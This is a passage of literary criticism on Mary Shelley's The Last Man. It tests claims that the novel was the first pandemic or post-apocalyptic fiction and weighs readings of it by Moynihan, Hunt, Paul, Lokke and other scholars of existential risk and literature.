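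Shelley's characters believe their plague is not contagious in the ordinary way, so they would dispute one of the conditions, that the disease be highly infectious. Their objection hardly matters, because the plague spreads across the world like a contagion. The earlier plague books that Verney has read, by Defoe and Brockden Brown, are each about an outbreak in a real city. Campbell mentions plague in half a line, as one of several causes of death. The encyclopedia names no earlier example and notes that stories describing a full pandemic as it happens remained uncommon for the rest of the nineteenth century.

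The same entry suggests that "Darkness" may be the first fiction to clearly show the whole planet undergoing a radical change. This claim has the same weakness as Moynihan's remark about the first novel, because Grainville had depicted the end of the world eleven years before Byron did.

Other writers call the book the first of a particular genre. Hunt calls it "the first modern post-apocalyptic pandemic novel", and The Library Company's *Pandemic Panic* says that people usually describe it as the first post-apocalyptic science fiction novel. Most of Shelley's story takes place before or during the disaster, though, and Verney is alone only at the end. Hunt's definition of "post-apocalyptic" still covers the book, because it includes any speculation about the aftermath of a catastrophe that threatens a person, a community or a species. Few other books could fit a label with so many adjectives,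 so being the first to fit it is weak evidence that Shelley was early in imagining extinction.

A library catalogue's description of Weninger (2017), *Sublime conclusions*, makes a larger claim, that Shelley "inaugurated two of the three paradigms" in which people imagine the end of their species. Her two are natural disaster, in *The Last Man*, and self-destruction through technology, in *Frankenstein*. The third and oldest is the religious apocalypse. Byron wrote about extinction by natural disaster before Shelley did, unless the paradigm requires a plague. In *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein tears up the unfinished mate he is making for his creature because he fears that their children might endanger the whole human species, so that novel contains only the risk of extinction.

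## What do existential-risk writers and scholars take from the novel?

Moynihan lists *The Last Man* in a timeline that he adapted from *X-Risk* (2020), his history of how people came to think about human extinction. He also argues that people became morally responsible for the future of the species once they understood it could end for good. Literary scholars have drawn other lessons from the novel, mostly about politics and humanity's place in nature. Shelley's plot supports some of these lessons better than others, and it supports Moynihan's argument less than the novel's place in his timeline suggests.

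### Moynihan's argument

Moynihan begins by contrasting apocalypse with extinction. In The Conversation, he writes that a last judgment reveals a universe that conforms to our idea of justice, so "Nothing was ever truly at stake." Extinction offers no such comfort, because he sees it as the end of meaning and morality themselves.

He attributes the late arrival of this thought to an older belief that nothing of value could ever be destroyed. Galileo, he reports, called an uninhabited world "naturally impossible" because it would be "morally unjustifiable". If every planet had its own people, losing one population mattered little. A British astronomer wrote in 1750 that the destruction of our planet would count for no more than "Birth-Days or Mortalities" do on earth. Diderot was confident that humans would evolve again. People with such beliefs had little reason to fear extinction or try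 to prevent it.

Geologists and astronomers gradually made these beliefs harder to hold. Moynihan concludes that if the universe does not protect what we value, our values are "entirely our own responsibility". He traces modern efforts to predict and prevent disasters back to this realisation.

In the timeline, Moynihan divides the history into four phases:

| Years | Name | Prevailing belief |
|---|---|---|
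| Prehistory to 1600 | Indestructible value | Whatever nature loses will return in time |
| 1600 to 1800 | Cosmic nonchalance | Planets can die, but others are full of people like us |
| 1800 to 1950 | Cosmic loneliness | Extinction is possible and permanent, but not urgent |
| About 1950 to the present | Astronomical value | Extinction is a pressing danger, often of our own making |

Shelley's novel falls in the timeline's phase of cosmic loneliness. Later entries cover nuclear weapons, which Moynihan says made extinction "a policy issue" for the first time, and artificial intelligence, including I. J. Good's 1965 speculation that an AI could keep improving itself until it far surpassed us.

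The novel fits its phase fairly well, because Shelley set the plague more than 260 years ahead, so her readers could accept the end of the species as possible without feeling any need to act. It fits less well with Moynihan's claim that extinction ends all meaning. Near Spoleto, Verney envies the animals because they have mates, homes and young that they cherish. In a passage that Solnit quotes, he looks at the sea, the woods and the birds and asks, "Where was pain and evil?" Things evidently still go well or badly on his earth, at least for animals. Moynihan could reply that he means human meaning, and he does use the phrase "humanly meaningful", but then extinction is a smaller loss than the end of all value.

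His argument also has a gap before its conclusion. If nobody else will preserve what we value, we have a reason to try, but we may still fail. Beard and Torres quote Byron's suggestion that people might one day use steam to tear up rocks and "hurl mountains" at an approaching comet. Shelley's characters have no comparable defence against the plague.

### When did people accept the idea?

Beard and Torres argue that the idea of human extinction became widely accepted only long after Shelley wrote. They list four obstacles to it. The first was the denial that species could die out, which Cuvier removed, and the second was the belief that humans stood apart from nature, which Darwin removed. The third was religious accounts of humanity's fate, which dominated until the nineteenth century, and Beard and Torres add that the "Age of Atheism" began only in the 1960s. The fourth was that scientists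 did not agree until after 1950 on anything that could kill everyone, apart from the slow running-down of the universe implied by the second law of thermodynamics.

The two histories conflict less than their dates suggest. Moynihan mainly asks when people could first think of permanent extinction, and his timeline shows how slowly the thought spread. In the 1830s, scientists turned against catastrophes as explanations, and he says this held up the study of large disasters for more than a century. After 1859, early evolutionary theory encouraged confidence in progress, and people worried about degeneration instead. As late as 1918, he notes, belief that something like humans would evolve again "remains high".

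Beard and Torres are inconsistent about when naturalistic ideas of human extinction began. The summary at the head of their chapter dates them to the later nineteenth century, but the text attributes them to artists early in the century, such as Byron and Shelley. The earlier date is right, since Byron's "Darkness" appeared in 1816.

None of the four obstacles stopped Shelley. Cuvier had already removed the first, and the other three mattered less to her than to scientists because, as a novelist, she could invent a cause of extinction without giving evidence for it or explaining it.

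Beard and Torres give the novel one paragraph. They suggest that, besides her bereavements, Shelley was influenced by how often her own life had failed to match the futures of equality and progress imagined by her parents, Godwin and Mary Wollstonecraft. Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024) follows the idea of extinction from the earliest Greek philosophers to present-day work on existential risk. The chapters of its historical half, "Existential Moods", move from "Beginnings of 'The End'" to entropy and then to "omnicide", the killing of all humans by human action. Shelley wrote before the first of these scientific fears, entropy, because the second law of thermodynamics dates from the early 1850s. Torres calls the opening chapter "An Apocalypse Without Kingdom", a phrase very close to Paley's description of the novel.

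### What *X-Risk* leaves out

In *Elites Against Extinction* (2021), a review of *X-Risk*, Tyler Harper objects that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book. British writers of the 1920s and 1930s who feared for the future of the species often wanted to control who had children. In 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which scientists grew embryos outside the womb. Without this, he wrote, civilisation would have collapsed because of "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that without eugenics "Humanity will gradually destroy itself."

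According to Harper, Moynihan describes Haldane's eugenics as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution" and himself recommends "bioenhancement" as the way to the future. Harper therefore considers the omission of eugenics deliberate. He can't prove the motive, but the timeline supports him on the wording. Its entry for about 1930 also omits eugenics, crediting Haldane and J. D. Bernal with ideas about "transhumanism" and "bioenhancement".

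Harper doesn't think today's researchers are villains, and he calls the aim of preventing extinction laudable. He also concedes that Haldane opposed imperialism and that Huxley spoke out against the Nazi programme.

His examples come from the decades after Darwin, so they do not affect Moynihan's account of 1826. They do matter for the lesson of responsibility, because people who take charge of the species' survival may also decide whose survival counts. Verney comes close to this. Although he has no theory of superior breeding, and Windsor also takes in refugees, he plans to preserve his own family there, and his wife is a king's daughter. In a passage quoted in Gheran's *The Crisis Literature of The Last Man* (2013), he calls the castle a retreat for "the wrecked bark of human society".

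### Hunt on politics and war

In her 2022 article, Hunt argues that people bring the disaster on themselves, and reads the novel as showing how unchecked quarrels between individuals grow into wars and then into larger catastrophes. She compares Shelley's plague with the one at Athens in 430 BCE. The general Pericles had brought the population inside the city walls to protect them from the Spartans, which shut them in with a disease that had arrived through the port. By her figures, it struck about 100,000 people, a quarter of the population. She thinks Shelley learned from this that bad political decisions kill people in a crisis. In her reading, the novel's leaders of England and France fail to stop the trade, travel and fighting that spread the infection.

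She had made a similar case at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, under the name Eileen Hunt Botting, in *Mary Shelley Created Frankenstein and Then a Pandemic* (2020). According to Notre Dame's summary of the article, the novel predicted both the political causes of a global plague and "collective solutions" for it. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the plot, in which no solution works.

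Ryland, the popular leader who abandons his office in terror, is Hunt's best evidence. Raymond also supports her case, because he orders his army into an infected city to win a victory.

Hunt is less convincing about where the plague comes from. She says that the battlefields of the war between Greece and Turkey "spawn" it, but in the novel it first appears on the Nile. The war may well help it spread, because Raymond's soldiers scatter to their homes before it reaches Athens, but this does much less to explain the deaths in Asia and the Americas.

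Adrian's government is a bigger difficulty for Hunt. If bad leadership were the main cause of the disaster, good leadership ought to save many people. Adrian leads well, and the plague still kills almost everyone. She argues that his government finally collapses into the lawlessness that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes feared, and that he and Verney then flee to France with "a frail thousand" survivors. But order in England lasts even after most of the population has died. The English leave because too few of them remain, and Adrian is still leading them at Versailles.

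Hunt also treats the plague as a symbol, "a bottomless sign for catastrophes" that include war and loneliness as well as disease. If the plague stands for human destructiveness, humans cause it almost by definition, and the plot is poor evidence about what drives an actual epidemic. Cameron's *Mary Shelley's Malthusian Objections in The Last Man* attributes the killing to blind and random nature, a reading that accounts better for the deaths under Adrian.

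Hunt's argument about the ending is stronger. She distinguishes humanity as a species, which may die out, from humanity as humaneness, which Verney can still practise. He keeps the dog, and Hunt notes that he gives up hunting and eats corn from abandoned granaries. This sort of responsibility doesn't depend on saving anyone, so it also describes Adrian, who keeps visiting hospitals though he can't cure the patients.

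### Paul on cooperation

Ronald Paul, of the University of Gothenburg, finds more hope in the English response than Hunt does. In *The radical challenge of Mary Shelley's The Last Man* (2024), he argues that the plague "opens up utopian spaces for active cooperation and political engagement". He points out that English households take in refugees from the continent, as they had during the French Revolution, and that Windsor Castle becomes "an asylum for the unhappy".

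Adrian's meeting with the invaders fits Paul's reading best. Adrian asks them whether man shall "be the enemy of man" while the plague is the enemy of everyone, and both armies lay down their weapons. Paul presents the invaders as half-starved Irish peasants and the truce as an alternative to England's violent history in Ireland. The association is reasonable, but it leaves out the North Americans who began the march.

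Paul overstates his case when he says the plague doesn't bring chaos and conflict. The invaders' march on London, the murders within families and the impostor's rule in Paris all contradict this. Cooperation in the novel depends heavily on particular people, above all Adrian, and needs constant work.

Paul also blames the plague for ending the reforms that Raymond and Adrian had planned. As Lord Protector, Raymond wanted to build canals and aqueducts, abolish poverty and banish disease. But he resigned over his visits to Evadne before the plague appeared anywhere, so his case fits Hunt's argument about private quarrels better than Paul's. Ryland's campaign against the aristocracy is a better example for Paul, because Ryland gave it up when the economy failed.

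Czigányik's *The Failure of Progress and the Example of Fraternity* (2021) follows the plot more closely. He writes that the plague annuls whatever social progress the English republic has made, though in his title he still credits the book with an example of fraternity. Adrian's truce saves people from dying in battle, but many of them later die of plague. The truce is good evidence that Shelley valued cooperation, but she doesn't suggest that cooperation could have prevented the extinction.

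### Lokke and humanity's place in nature

Kari Lokke draws a more radical lesson. She argues that the novel refuses to put humanity at the centre of the universe and questions our privileged position in nature, and she calls this a "profound and prophetic challenge to Western humanism". In a sentence Gheran quotes, she says that monarchists, republicans, democrats and other political types all prove "ineffectual in the face of universal pestilence". Gheran agrees, though he considers Adrian's efforts the only truly heroic ones in the book.

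Much of the novel supports Lokke. Ryland and Adrian differ greatly in courage and principle, but neither can stop the disease, while the animals do well. Verney is slower than Lokke to accept the lesson. He writes his memoir after the English have died out, yet on its first page, which Albernaz quotes, he says that England, judged by mental power, "far outweighed countries of larger extent and more numerous population".

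Gheran adds that the plague results from humanity's separation from nature, and wonders whether Verney survives because he grew up half wild. But the plague also kills villagers, who live closer to nature than Londoners do.

Rigby offers a way to combine Lokke's reading with part of Hunt's. Human beings depend on a biosphere that "was not designed for our exclusive benefit", but how they organise their societies affects how vulnerable they are to it. On this view, politics can make a plague worse without causing it. This fits the early part of the epidemic, when the English trust their race and their air to protect them, better than the later years, when they have stopped deceiving themselves and still die.

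Merrival, the astronomer, is the character who most resembles a modern writer on the far future. His calculations about later generations distract him from the plague, but he assumes that those generations will exist and does nothing to protect them. He therefore does not fit well as a satire on longtermism, the ethical view, associated with the Effective Altruism movement, that gives great weight to future generations.

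This is close to the complacency that Moynihan describes in people who thought value could not be destroyed, so Merrival supports the first half of Moynihan's argument. A man who never considers that humanity might end won't try to prevent it. Merrival doesn't support the second half, because his family's deaths leave him unable to do anything. Adrian accepts responsibility, but only for the people around him, and he never claims to know how to save the species.

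### The novel as evidence

Tonn and Tonn call the novel a "human extinction scenario" and compare it with modern futures studies, in which researchers use imagined futures to think about real ones. Beard and Torres grant that fiction has drawn attention to long-term dangers and influenced many people in their field, but warn that storytellers favor what will engage readers over what is most likely. Bostrom calls the resulting error "good-story bias". People who get their ideas about the future mainly from stories may think a boring scenario "too far-fetched to be worth taking seriously".

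H. G. Wells made the opposite complaint in an 1897 essay, which Beard and Torres use as an epigraph. He called extinction a "sober probability" and predicted that reviewers would call the theme "utterly impossible" if any author put it in a tale. Both complaints can be true, since readers can believe too readily in exciting disasters and still dismiss a likely one because they met it in a novel.

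Shelley resists the bias in one respect. She doesn't let Adrian find a cure, as an author who wanted only to please probably would have, and her reviewers disliked the result. The bias shows more clearly in the number of survivors. A last-man story needs one person to tell it, and Shelley has to work hard to leave only one. By Hunt's count, about a thousand people leave England, and four are alive when the plague ends. Shelley then uses typhus and a storm to kill three of them.

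Real epidemics have left far more people alive than the novel's plague does. Moynihan writes that the Black Death killed up to 200 million people in Europe and North Africa, including around 60 per cent of Europe's population, and that Covid-19 did not itself threaten the survival of the species. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of a billion people, roughly the world's population in 1826, would still leave 100,000 alive. They might be too scattered to keep a civilisation going, but the species would have a far better chance of surviving than it has with Verney alone.

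These comparisons concern natural diseases. Moynihan's timeline records that in 2012 researchers engineered highly lethal and highly virulent strains of the H5N1 influenza virus, and *X-Risk* lists designer pandemics among the dangers people now debate. Past epidemics are a weaker guide to a designed disease. The kinds of human action that could cause such an outbreak, such as a laboratory accident or an attack, are also known, and governments could try to prevent them. Hunt's political reading and Moynihan's lesson of responsibility would both apply more directly to a designed disease than to Shelley's plague, whose origin nobody in the novel discovers.
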